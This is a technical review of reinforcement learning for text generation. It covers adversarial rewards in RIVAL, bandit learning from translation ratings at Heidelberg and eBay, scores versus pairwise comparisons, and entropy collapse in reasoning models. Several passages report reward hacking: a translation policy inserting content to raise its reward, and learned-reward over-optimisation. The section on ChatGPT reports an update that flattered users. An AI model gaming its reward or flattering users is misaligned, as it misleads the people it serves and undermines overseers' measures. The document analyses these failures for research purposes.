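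Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the recommended setting for the pretrained model is 1. This again matches the models on temperature but not on quality or variety. One of their comparisons is closer to what a temperature sweep would provide. On algebra problems, a model trained only by reinforcement learning and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49%, but the first had twice as much variety among its correct answers, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain the difference in variety. They also cite a 2025 result that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training, which would make the loss more serious than in the simple example above. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* gives one reason to expect this. It separates the variety of next-token predictions, which temperature controls directly,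 from the variety of finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

RLHF researchers largely rediscovered the loss of variety, though some vocabulary and tools carried over, including the term "mode collapse" and Self-BLEU. Two studies before Kirk and colleagues' used Self-BLEU on RLHF models, but neither used the temperature sweep or cited Caccia and colleagues.

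### Adversarial rewards return

The discriminator was later reused as a remedy for over-optimised reward models. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate the subtitles of Chinese videos into English. They first tried ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained to prefer GPT-4o's translations to Qwen's. The reward model told the two apart 99.5% of the time, but as training went on, the policy learned to add content that was not in the original. The reward kept rising, while GPT-4o's ratings of the translations first improved and then declined. *SeqGAN* (Yu and colleagues, 2016) had reported a similar failure when the discriminator fell behind the generator.

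RIVAL retrains the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. In each round, the reward model learns to score translations from a stronger source above the policy's latest ones, and the policy then trains against it with GRPO. Several differences from SeqGAN should make this more stable:

- The policy starts as a capable chat model, and the reward model, with 72 billion parameters, is about ten times its size.
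- The reward model compares two translations of the same source text, so it can't reward fluent writing on an unrelated subject as easily as SeqGAN's discriminator could.
- There are only three long rounds, and the reward model also trains on some of the policy's translations from earlier rounds, which discourages a return to old exploits.
- In some experiments, the reward model also learns to predict BLEU, which ties the reward to a fixed standard.

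The paper's objective includes a penalty on KL divergence, but the training details list its weight as zero, so the penalty cannot explain the results.

On subtitles, without the BLEU prediction, GPT-4o's average rating rose from 3.13 out of 4 for the starting model to 3.26 after one round and 3.68 after two, then fell to 3.53 after the third. Supervised fine-tuning on the same source texts reached 3.46. Retraining the reward model therefore helped but did not make training fully stable. GPT-4o was not a neutral judge, because it had also written the translations that the policy was learning to match, but Li and colleagues report that its ratings agreed closely with those of three people.

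They used the BLEU prediction on news translation, which had independent reference translations. The table shows BLEU and COMETKiwi (a quality estimation score) after the third round.

| | English-Chinese BLEU | English-Chinese COMETKiwi | Chinese-English BLEU | Chinese-English COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
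| RIVAL | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| RIVAL with BLEU prediction | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

With the BLEU prediction, RIVAL beat supervised fine-tuning on both scores in both directions. It also did less damage to translation between English and German, which was not part of the training. English-German BLEU fell from 27.23 to 25.25 with RIVAL and to 22.16 with supervised fine-tuning.

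The subtitle experiment is also a form of distillation, with GPT-4o as the teacher. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probability for every token, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide. An adversarial reward needs only the teacher's finished text, so the student can still train on its own output without those probabilities.

Li and colleagues credit Goodfellow's 2014 paper for the adversarial idea, so that idea carried over from image generation. They cite several early papers on reinforcement learning for translation but not SeqGAN, so they appear to have rediscovered its combination of a retrained discriminator and policy gradient. Their results do not overturn Caccia and colleagues' finding that maximum likelihood beats GANs at every level of variety, because RIVAL's scores measure only quality, which matters more than variety in translation. Those scores could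 also rise if the policy became more predictable.

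## Learning from people's ratings of translations

RIVAL's reward model needed good translations to compare with the policy's, and BLEU needs a reference for every sentence. Professional translations are expensive, and some languages and subjects have few of them. Ratings are cheaper, because a bilingual reader can judge a translation much faster than write one, and users of a translation service may rate its output for free. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers, many of them at Heidelberg University, studied how a translation system could learn from ratings. They ran into several difficulties that came up again when RLHF was later applied to large language models.

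### One score and no right answer

*Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) describes a learner that produces one translation of a sentence and receives only a score for it. The learner isn't given a correct translation or the scores that other translations would have received. This is called bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler learns what the chosen machine pays but not what the others would have paid. "Structured prediction" means predicting an output with many connected parts, such as a sentence.

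In these early experiments, a program simulated the user by computing BLEU against a hidden reference translation and giving the learner only the score. The statistical translation system improved about as much as systems that learned from more informative feedback.

Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, compared learning from scores with learning from a choice between two outputs. Learning from pairs was faster and its updates were less noisy. Citing research on human decisions, they also expected people to find pairs easier to judge, but they simulated the judgments in their own experiments.

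In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017), Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler applied the method to neural networks. They trained a French-English model on European Parliament proceedings, then adapted it to news commentary and TED talks using only simulated scores, which raised BLEU by up to 4.08 and 5.89 points respectively. They updated the model with REINFORCE, using one sampled translation per sentence. Shen and colleagues had scored up to 100 candidates per sentence, which no user would do. A leave-one-out baseline needs more than one sample per sentence, so Kreutzer and colleagues used a running average of the rewards for other sentences instead.

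### Simulated raters

Human ratings are less exact than BLEU. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, treated sentence-level BLEU as an expert's true opinion, a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and distorted it in three ways:

- **Coarse ratings** round the score to one of $g+1$ levels, $\text{round}(gs)/g$.
- **Noisy ratings** add random error with a mean of zero. Its size came from 7,200 translations that several online workers had each rated. The standard deviation is close to zero for the worst and best translations and about a third of the scale in the middle.
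- **Skewed ratings** replace $s$ with $s^\rho$. A harsh rater has $\rho$ above 1 and a generous one has $\rho$ below 1.

Applied to the three translations from the first worked example, the formulas give:

| | True score | Two levels | Six levels | Standard deviation of a noisy rating | Harsh, $\rho = 4$ | Generous, $\rho = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
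| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.97 |

If the ratings have only two levels, B and C can't be told apart. If the ratings are as noisy as human ones, a single rating of A is higher than a single rating of B about 41% of the time, even though B is better.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on TED talks with a policy gradient method and a critic. With undistorted ratings, one pass through about 165,000 sentences raised average sentence-level BLEU by 2.82 points for German-English and 1.08 for Chinese-English. Rounding the ratings to six or more levels did no harm, and even two levels left a gain of at least one point. Noise did the most harm; the model could handle about a fifth of the variance found in human ratings, but the full variance reduced the gain by about 30%. Most of the skews tested preserved at least 90% of the gain, though the harshest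 reduced it by 35% on Chinese-English.

These results are encouraging only for raters who are imprecise but still respond to translation quality, as all the simulated raters did. Rounding scores can create ties but never reverses an order, random noise averages out, and raising scores to a power keeps the best translation ranked highest. The simulations did not cover raters who consistently prefer worse translations or who respond to something other than quality.

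### Star ratings on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) made what they describe as the first attempt to improve machine translation with feedback from real users. eBay translated English product titles into Spanish and invited customers to rate each translation from one to five stars. It collected 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, half of which averaged five stars.

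Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the translations again. Their average scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05), and they barely agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Three other annotators were asked only to accept or reject the customers' ratings. They agreed with one another more often (a kappa of 0.45), but accepted just 42% of the ratings, mostly high ones. Customers gave one title about bean seeds one star, but the experts gave it 4.66. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that a customer may be rating the picture, the product or the purchase instead of the translation.

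The learning had to happen offline. A commercial service shows only its most likely translation, and updating it live could expose customers to worse ones. The new model therefore learned from a log of translations that an older system had written. For a batch $B$ of logged translations, one of the training objectives was, in simplified form,

$$\sum_{h \in B} \big(r_h - \bar r\big)\, \frac{p_\theta(y_h \mid x_h)}{\sum_{b \in B} p_\theta(y_b \mid x_b)}$$

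where $r_h$ is the rating and $\bar r$ the running average. Without the denominator and the average, the model could increase the objective by making every logged translation more likely, including those with poor ratings. The denominator makes the translations in a batch compete for probability.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.38 |
| Offline learning from stars | 28.19 |
| The same, with the stars shuffled | 28.19 |
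| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.35 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| Imitating all logged translations | 34.47 |

Training on customers' real ratings worked no better than training on ratings assigned to the wrong titles. With simulated BLEU ratings of product titles, the same algorithm reached 30.19, and it fell back to 28.20 when those ratings were shuffled, so the algorithm was not the cause.

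A second method also trained a reward estimator on the stars. The estimator's predictions correlated at only 0.10 with the customers' ratings, compared with 0.87 when the same kind of network learned to predict BLEU. Training the translation model against the estimator raised the estimated reward by 1.49 points from 53.93 but left BLEU at 28.41, and the output needed more editing to match the references. The estimator gave high scores to badly flawed translations. This was over-optimisation of a learned reward, more than a year before Ziegler and colleagues' experiments.

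Customers' searches supplied a better signal. When a customer searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products, and showed their titles in Spanish. A click suggested that the product was relevant, and the query contained Spanish terms that the translation could use. One customer searched for a bicycle lock with the word "candado", but eBay's title used "cerradura". Kreutzer and colleagues used 164,065 clicked titles and rewarded the new model for each word that matched the query.

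BLEU rose to 34.52, about six points above the starting model. Nearly all of this gain came from imitating the logged translations, which reached 34.39 without the word rewards. The rewards had a clearer effect on the share of words in the translated titles that matched the query, which rose from 63.2% to 68.1%. The rewards were based on these same matches, so the improvement is partly another case of training on the test metric. Kreutzer and colleagues kept the imitation loss because a model trained on matches alone would have learned to write only the words of the query. The search data helped improve the model, but the results do not establish that clicks can replace judgements of translation quality.

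### From filtered ratings to best-of-*k* training

The "imitating" rows in the eBay table use bandit-to-supervised conversion. One discards the outputs with low ratings and trains on the rest as if people had written them. With plain maximum likelihood, this is equivalent to a policy gradient on the logged outputs with a reward of 1 for those kept, 0 for those discarded, and no baseline. Discarded outputs have no effect, so the model never learns directly to avoid them. (eBay's mixed version also rewarded the model's own samples for resembling the kept translations.)

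Ahmadian and colleagues connect this older technique with methods such as RAFT, which trains on the best of $k$ answers to each prompt. In the worked example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and rise in quality in that order. The best of four draws is C unless all four miss it, and A only if all four are A:

$$P(A) = 0.6^4 = 0.13, \qquad P(B) = 0.9^4 - 0.6^4 = 0.53, \qquad P(C) = 1 - 0.9^4 = 0.34$$

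A policy that learned to match these targets would raise its expected reward from 0.48 to 0.62 in one round.

RAFT compares answers to the same prompt, but eBay had only one translation per title, so its five-star filter compared translations of different titles. Such a filter can favor titles that are easy to translate or products that people like. Ahmadian and colleagues write that the conversion had been successful before RLHF, citing work by Kreutzer and by another Heidelberg researcher. At eBay, the ratings contributed little to that success, since a random selection of translations worked about as well. The model improved mainly because it was trained on product titles, which its original training data had lacked.

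The technique returned in RAFT, but Ahmadian and colleagues drew the connection later, when explaining a method that others had proposed, so it looks more like the technique was rediscovered than carried over.

### Scores or comparisons

The failure at eBay raised the question of how to collect ratings that a model can learn from. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared two rating formats on the same 800 translations of German sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students scored the translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen others saw them as 400 pairs and chose the better translation or "no preference". Some items appeared twice to test whether raters were consistent.

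The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It also normalised the five-point scores by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. If a lenient rater gives three translations 3, 4 and 5 and a strict one gives them 1, 2 and 3, their normalised scores are identical.

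| | Five-point scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After normalising | 0.28 | – |
| After dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters left) | 0.39 (5 raters left) |
| After dropping disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters' agreement with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Neither scoring translations nor comparing them in pairs was better on every measure. Agreement between raters was nearly the same for both formats before the researchers normalised the scores. After normalising, agreement was higher for scores than for pairs, and the gap widened when the researchers dropped inconsistent raters, though this left very few people. Raters were more consistent with themselves on pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they found pairs slightly easier. The choice of translations probably favoured pairs, because the researchers had picked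 translations that differed greatly in their overlap with the reference. Raters had the most trouble with pairs when the two translations were similar or similarly bad.

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) later overstated this result in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. They wrote that the common belief that pairwise comparisons are more reliable than ratings had proved false for translation, and cited inter-rater agreement of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. Those figures cover only the raters left after filtering.

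Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler then trained a reward estimator on each kind of feedback. The estimator for scores learned to predict the average normalised rating. For pairs they used the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the usual choice in RLHF:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

If one translation's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Pairwise preferences therefore don't show whether both translations are good or both are bad.

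The estimators' rewards correlated only weakly with how much editing the translations needed, at 0.22 for scores and 0.13 for pairs. Reinforcement learning with these rewards still raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1 for scores and 27.8 for pairs. Learning directly from the 800 logged scores, without an estimator, reached 27.5, and learning from unlimited simulated feedback reached 32.5.

The experiment's design weakens the case for scores over pairwise choices. Eight hundred scores contain more information than 400 choices, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of format. The estimators also trained on 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores to prevent overfitting, so the human ratings may not account for all of the improvement. The running-average baseline also favored scores because it compares rewards across sentences, and pairwise choices don't show how good either translation is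 overall. With a leave-one-out baseline, any constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels out, so a policy can learn from pairwise choices without that information.

### Why RLHF used comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues first asked people to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but abandoned this approach. Good raters often used the scale differently from one another, so their ratings needed normalising. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a careless worker could pass quality checks with a simple strategy. Raters also adjusted their standards as the policy changed, so ratings from different times weren't comparable. Experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, and they switched to asking people to pick the best of four outputs.

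These reasons are compatible with the 2018 results. Kreutzer and her co-authors could normalise each rater's scores because the translations came from two fixed systems. Normalising does not correct for changes in a rater's standards while the policy is learning, whereas in a comparison such a change affects all the options at once.

Comparisons did not produce much agreement either. Ziegler and colleagues had several people answer some of the same questions and labelled a sample themselves:

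| Same choice out of four | Positive sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a hired rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of their paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and hired raters, which conflicts with the appendix.)

Roughly correcting the agreement rates for chance allows a comparison with the translation study. Subtracting 25% and dividing by the remaining 75% gives 0.17 and 0.28 for the hired raters. It gives just under 0.5 for the researchers, who knew what they wanted but still disagreed on almost four questions in ten. The students' alpha on pairs was 0.24 before filtering. The hired raters therefore seem to have been about as inconsistent as the students, though the tasks and the exact measures differ.

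Ziegler and colleagues explain that raters often have to choose between outputs with different faults, such as an inaccurate summary and an incomplete one. They doubt that averaging more labels would solve every practical problem this causes, and suggest asking people to describe a fault or propose a correction instead. Disagreement was one problem with their labels, and another was that some raters apparently rewarded copying because it was easy to check.

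The paper cites the 2018 reliability study, but only in a list of experiments that used human evaluations as rewards. It took its format from Paul Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on games and simulated robots, which Kreutzer and her co-authors had also followed for their pairwise estimator. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, later research has mostly refined these early design choices instead of questioning them. In 2020, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence complained that OpenAI's papers promoted pairwise preferences without evaluating their reliability. The complaint is unfair to Ziegler and colleagues, who had published their agreement rates, though not a side-by-side test against scores.

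### Thumbs up in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI had a problem like eBay's on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it. The company said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

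OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's memory, and thought the changes may have done the damage together. Its account does not isolate the effect of the ratings. Still, the ratings seem to have failed in a different way from eBay's stars, which contained almost no usable information about translation quality. A thumbs-up is probably a good indication of whether an answer pleased the user. Answers that please users are often good, but rewarding them also rewards flattery. Collecting more ratings would reduce random noise, but it would only measure this preference more precisely.

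The same kind of feedback also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update, since its trials with small groups of users measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company went ahead because the trials were favourable, although some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". A measure used in the reward is a weak check on the result, as translation researchers found when they trained on one neural metric and needed another to detect the damage.

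### An overlooked comparison

RLHF researchers carried over the bandit formulation but cited the reliability study only in passing, and their reasons for using comparisons came from their own failed attempt to use ratings. OpenAI seems to have rediscovered the warning about user feedback, though its staff may well have known of the earlier work, since a company's account of a failed update would not normally cite research papers. The warning still applies, because a stronger model doesn't change what a user's click or rating measures.

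## Why policy gradient narrows a model's choices

A policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from text it samples itself, which is mostly text it already gives a high probability. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that policy gradient therefore tends to raise the probability of tokens that were already the most likely, almost regardless of the reward. They called this the peakiness effect, where peakiness is how concentrated probability is on the few most likely tokens. Six years later, researchers training reasoning models reported a similar narrowing and called it entropy collapse.

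Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The peakier a policy is, the lower its entropy. Entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same token. With three options, it is at most 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

### What one update does

Suppose the policy samples token $i$, receives reward $r$, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline $b$. With learning rate $\eta$, the softmax derivative from the first worked example gives these changes to the logits:

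$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(r-b)(1-p_i), \qquad \Delta z_j = -\eta\,(r-b)\,p_j \quad (j \ne i)$$

If the reward is above the baseline, the update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. In the example, translations A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A is the most likely but the worst of the three, and the expected update lowers its logit. Without a baseline, however, six in ten updates raise it, and only draws of B and C lower it. Choshen and colleagues point out that a translation model rarely samples more than a handful of times after the same source sentence and prefix, so it may never draw B or C.

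Suppose that all three translations earn a reward of 1. The expected gradient is zero, but each step still changes the policy. The table shows the result of one step from a starting entropy of 0.90, with a learning rate of 1 and no baseline.

| Translation drawn | Chance | New probabilities of A, B, C | New entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.74, 0.18, 0.07 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.32, 0.59, 0.09 | 0.89 |
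| C | 0.1 | 0.41, 0.28, 0.31 | 1.08 |
| Average | | | 0.81 |

The changes to each logit average out to zero, but the average entropy falls. The mean probability of A drops from 0.60 to 0.58, while the mean probability of the most likely translation after the step, which may no longer be A, rises from 0.60 to 0.66. With a much smaller learning rate, the average change in entropy is almost zero, though six in ten steps still lower it. A baseline of 1 would prevent all of this by making every update zero.

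*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for which rewards sharpen a distribution. Raising one token's logit lowers the entropy $H$ if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$ and increases the entropy if it is below. In the example, $e^{-H}$ is 0.41, so raising A's logit sharpens the distribution and raising B's or C's flattens it. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly splits the effect of an update into the advantage and a term that depends only on the token and its context.

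### Simulations with a full vocabulary

Choshen and colleagues simulated a policy that picks one token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting logits taken from a trained translation model. In one setting, they gave every token a reward of 1 and took a single REINFORCE step from each of 10,000 starting distributions. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, and the total probability of the ten most likely tokens rose far more often than it fell.

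In the other setting, the reward was 2 for a target token, 1 for the rest of the ten initially most likely tokens, and 0 for all others. This imitates a decent model that prefers slightly wrong words. Even the exact gradient can initially be larger for a wrong token than for the target. Suppose the top token has probability 0.5 and reward 1, the target has probability 0.05 and reward 2, and all other tokens have reward 0. The average reward $J$ is 0.6, so the gradient $p_j(r_j - J)$ is 0.20 for the top token and 0.07 for the target. The top token stops gaining once the average reward reaches 1, but by then the policy may hardly ever sample the target.

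The target became the most likely token within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second most likely. When it started below fourth, its probability barely rose even after a million steps, Choshen and colleagues' rough estimate of the length of real training. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001. They used a learning rate of 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value for translation, because smaller rates did not improve the reward. The simulated rewards had no noise, which made learning easier. They were also never negative, which slowed it; Choshen and colleagues mention that the simulation converged faster when they centred the rewards on zero.

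They then trained a real German-English Transformer with a reward based on BLEU. Average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. The model now ranked more reference tokens first and fewer second, with little consistent change in the other top ranks. These shifts could not correct many of the pretrained model's errors, because when it did not rank the reference token first, it ranked it fourth or lower about half the time.

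Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to improve a translation model only if the model was already "nearly" correct. They also suspected that the gain in BLEU had little to do with the reward, partly because a constant reward produced almost the same gain. Caccia and colleagues had already matched the gains of language GANs by lowering the temperature. The peakiness effect offered a reason why training would have the same result as lowering the temperature.

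Shen and colleagues' minimum risk training had a different weakness. It compares sampled candidates only with one another, and Choshen and colleagues proved that it doesn't maximise the expected reward. In their small counterexample, it settles on a parameter value of about 0.295, which gives an expected reward of 0.5605. The best value, 0.25, gives only slightly more, 0.5625. In the simulations, the method was also poor at moving a target up from third place. It made the distribution only slightly peakier, probably because tokens outside the sample don't lose probability.

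### A reply from translation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, objected that these experiments had neglected two standard tools, the baseline and the sampling temperature. They trained two German-English models on TED talks with BLEU as the reward. One had already been trained on TED talks, while the other had been trained on a general translation dataset and had to adapt. The table shows the relative increase in the top token's average probability, and the BLEU score when the model picks the most likely token at each step.

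| Training | Familiar text: top token | BLEU | Unfamiliar text: top token | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | 33.49 | – | 19.74 |
| Policy gradient | +25% | 33.84 | +89% | 22.34 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +17% | 33.88 | +79% | 21.26 |
| Temperature 0.8 | +30% | 33.80 | +95% | 23.27 |
| Rewards rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | +24% | 33.91 | +88% | 23.23 |
| Running-average baseline | +28% | 34.20 | +95% | 24.31 |
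| Minimum risk training | +33% | 34.52 | +104% | 26.98 |
| Self-training without rewards | – | – | +99% | 19.74 |

Temperature controlled peakiness. Sampling at 1.2 made the top token's probability rise less, but this made almost no difference to BLEU on familiar text. The baseline, by contrast, improved the translations while making the model slightly peakier.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that peakiness cannot explain the gains. Rescaled rewards beat the plain policy gradient without making the model peakier, and self-training, in which the model imitates its own translations, made it much peakier without improving it. Peakiness alone is therefore not enough, but it may still be related to the gains, because the reward-trained models that improved most on unfamiliar text were generally also the peakiest. This pattern is to be expected in any model that becomes more confident as it learns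 which translations are good.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also counted how often the reference token appeared at each rank. Training at a higher temperature moved more of these tokens out of the lowest ranks, and so did centring the rewards by subtracting a baseline. Choshen and colleagues had found that centring stopped their translation model from learning, but in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments it added one to two BLEU points on unfamiliar text.

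The difference probably comes from how much the models still had to learn. Choshen and colleagues had used the same dataset for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer's gains were also small on familiar text. They agree that all these methods would fail from a random start, where no sampled translation earns a reward. The claim about "nearly" correct models was therefore too strong, but a policy must sometimes produce an output worth rewarding.

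### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

In RLVR the narrowing is much more severe. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty or any other protection for entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. One curve described the relationship between accuracy $R$ and entropy:

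$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Accuracy can't rise above $b - a$, its value when entropy is zero. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.7, for example, accuracy is 0.37 when entropy is 0.5 and peaks at 0.5 when entropy reaches zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues caution that other models and training methods have shown different patterns.

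To explain the fall, they use a formula for the change in entropy after a small policy gradient step:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{j \sim p}\big(\log p_j,\; p_j A_j\big)$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of token $j$, and the covariance is taken over tokens sampled from the policy. Entropy falls if likely tokens tend to have high advantages. With the original rewards in the worked example, the most likely translation is the worst one, and one exact gradient step raises entropy from 0.90 to 0.92. If A and C swap rewards, the most likely translation is the best one, and such a step lowers entropy to 0.86.

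A good base model's most likely choices are usually right, so even a perfectly accurate gradient makes it more confident. This cause is different from the one in the constant-reward simulation. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence better predicted correctness.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested the formula in five training settings and found that the covariance was only weakly correlated with the change in entropy from one step to the next. They suspect this is because the formula assumes plain gradient steps, while developers usually train language models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. However, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reported a rank correlation of 0.986, and the covariance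 correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints in 42 of 44 cases. Checkpoints are normally many steps apart, so noise that hides the pattern in single steps may average out between them.

Jin and colleagues also showed that a model can improve without losing entropy. They added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting level, and the model averaged 45.4% on five mathematics tests, compared with 45.0% for ordinary GRPO. This result is consistent with Cui and colleagues' curve, which describes training without such measures.

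### Keeping entropy up

In the softmax update, a positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token, which is usually one that was already likely, and a negative advantage lowers it. Jin and colleagues trained one model without the negative updates, and its entropy ended at 0.015, close to the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO. Another model, trained without the positive updates, ended at 0.88. Their remedy is to reduce the weight of positive updates when entropy is too low.

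Cui and colleagues limit the update only on the few tokens with the highest covariance. At the first training step of one model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Leaving some of these tokens out of the update raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics tests from 45.8% to 50.3%, and applying a KL penalty to them raised it to 52.2%. The choice of tokens may matter less than these gains suggest. When Jin and colleagues instead left out randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages, their model averaged 44.9%, compared with 45.0% under the covariance rule.

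Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, propose two remedies that respond to entropy as it changes. REPO adjusts each token's advantage according to how likely the token was:

$$A'_j = A_j - \beta\,(\log p_j + H)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ in the worked example, A loses 0.04, B gains 0.03 and C gains 0.14. The algorithm doubles the adjustment if entropy is below its initial level and halves it if entropy is above that level. ADAPO instead raises PPO's upper clipping limit when entropy is low. The usual limit of 20% allows a token with probability 0.01 to rise only to 0.012 before its updates stop, which holds back rare tokens more than common ones.

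Without such measures, models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy in Petrenko and colleagues' experiments. The harm was clearest when the researchers trained the models on a second task. Models trained with GRPO on competition mathematics later learned to use software tools less well than models that had kept their entropy. Models trained on tool use first likewise learned mathematics less well.

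Some of the collapse came from rounding. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format, and Petrenko and colleagues proved that this makes the ratio between new and old probabilities too large on average. Tokens whose probability is rising therefore reach PPO's upper limit too early, and those whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late. On one task, DAPO made entropy collapse, but it increased entropy after the researchers corrected this bias and switched to a more precise 16-bit format. Earlier reports of collapse may be partly due to such software details.

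### Does narrowing cost a model any abilities?

A narrower policy is more reliable on problems it usually solves, but it may stop finding rare solutions to others. Researchers test this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

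With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or 0.53. Which of two models scores higher can depend on $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 5% of the time, while a trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. At $k = 1$ the trained model has the better average, 45% against 12.5%, but at $k = 64$ the base model averages 98% and the trained model 50%.

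*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of reversal in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Trained models outperformed their base models when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model over the course of GRPO training on competition mathematics.

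| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The losses are small compared with the gains, and not every algorithm caused them. In the same comparison, models trained with PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ had a pass@256 of 69.2% to 69.7% on the new problems, slightly above the base model. On the easier MATH-500 test, most of the trained models also scored above the base model at $k = 256$.

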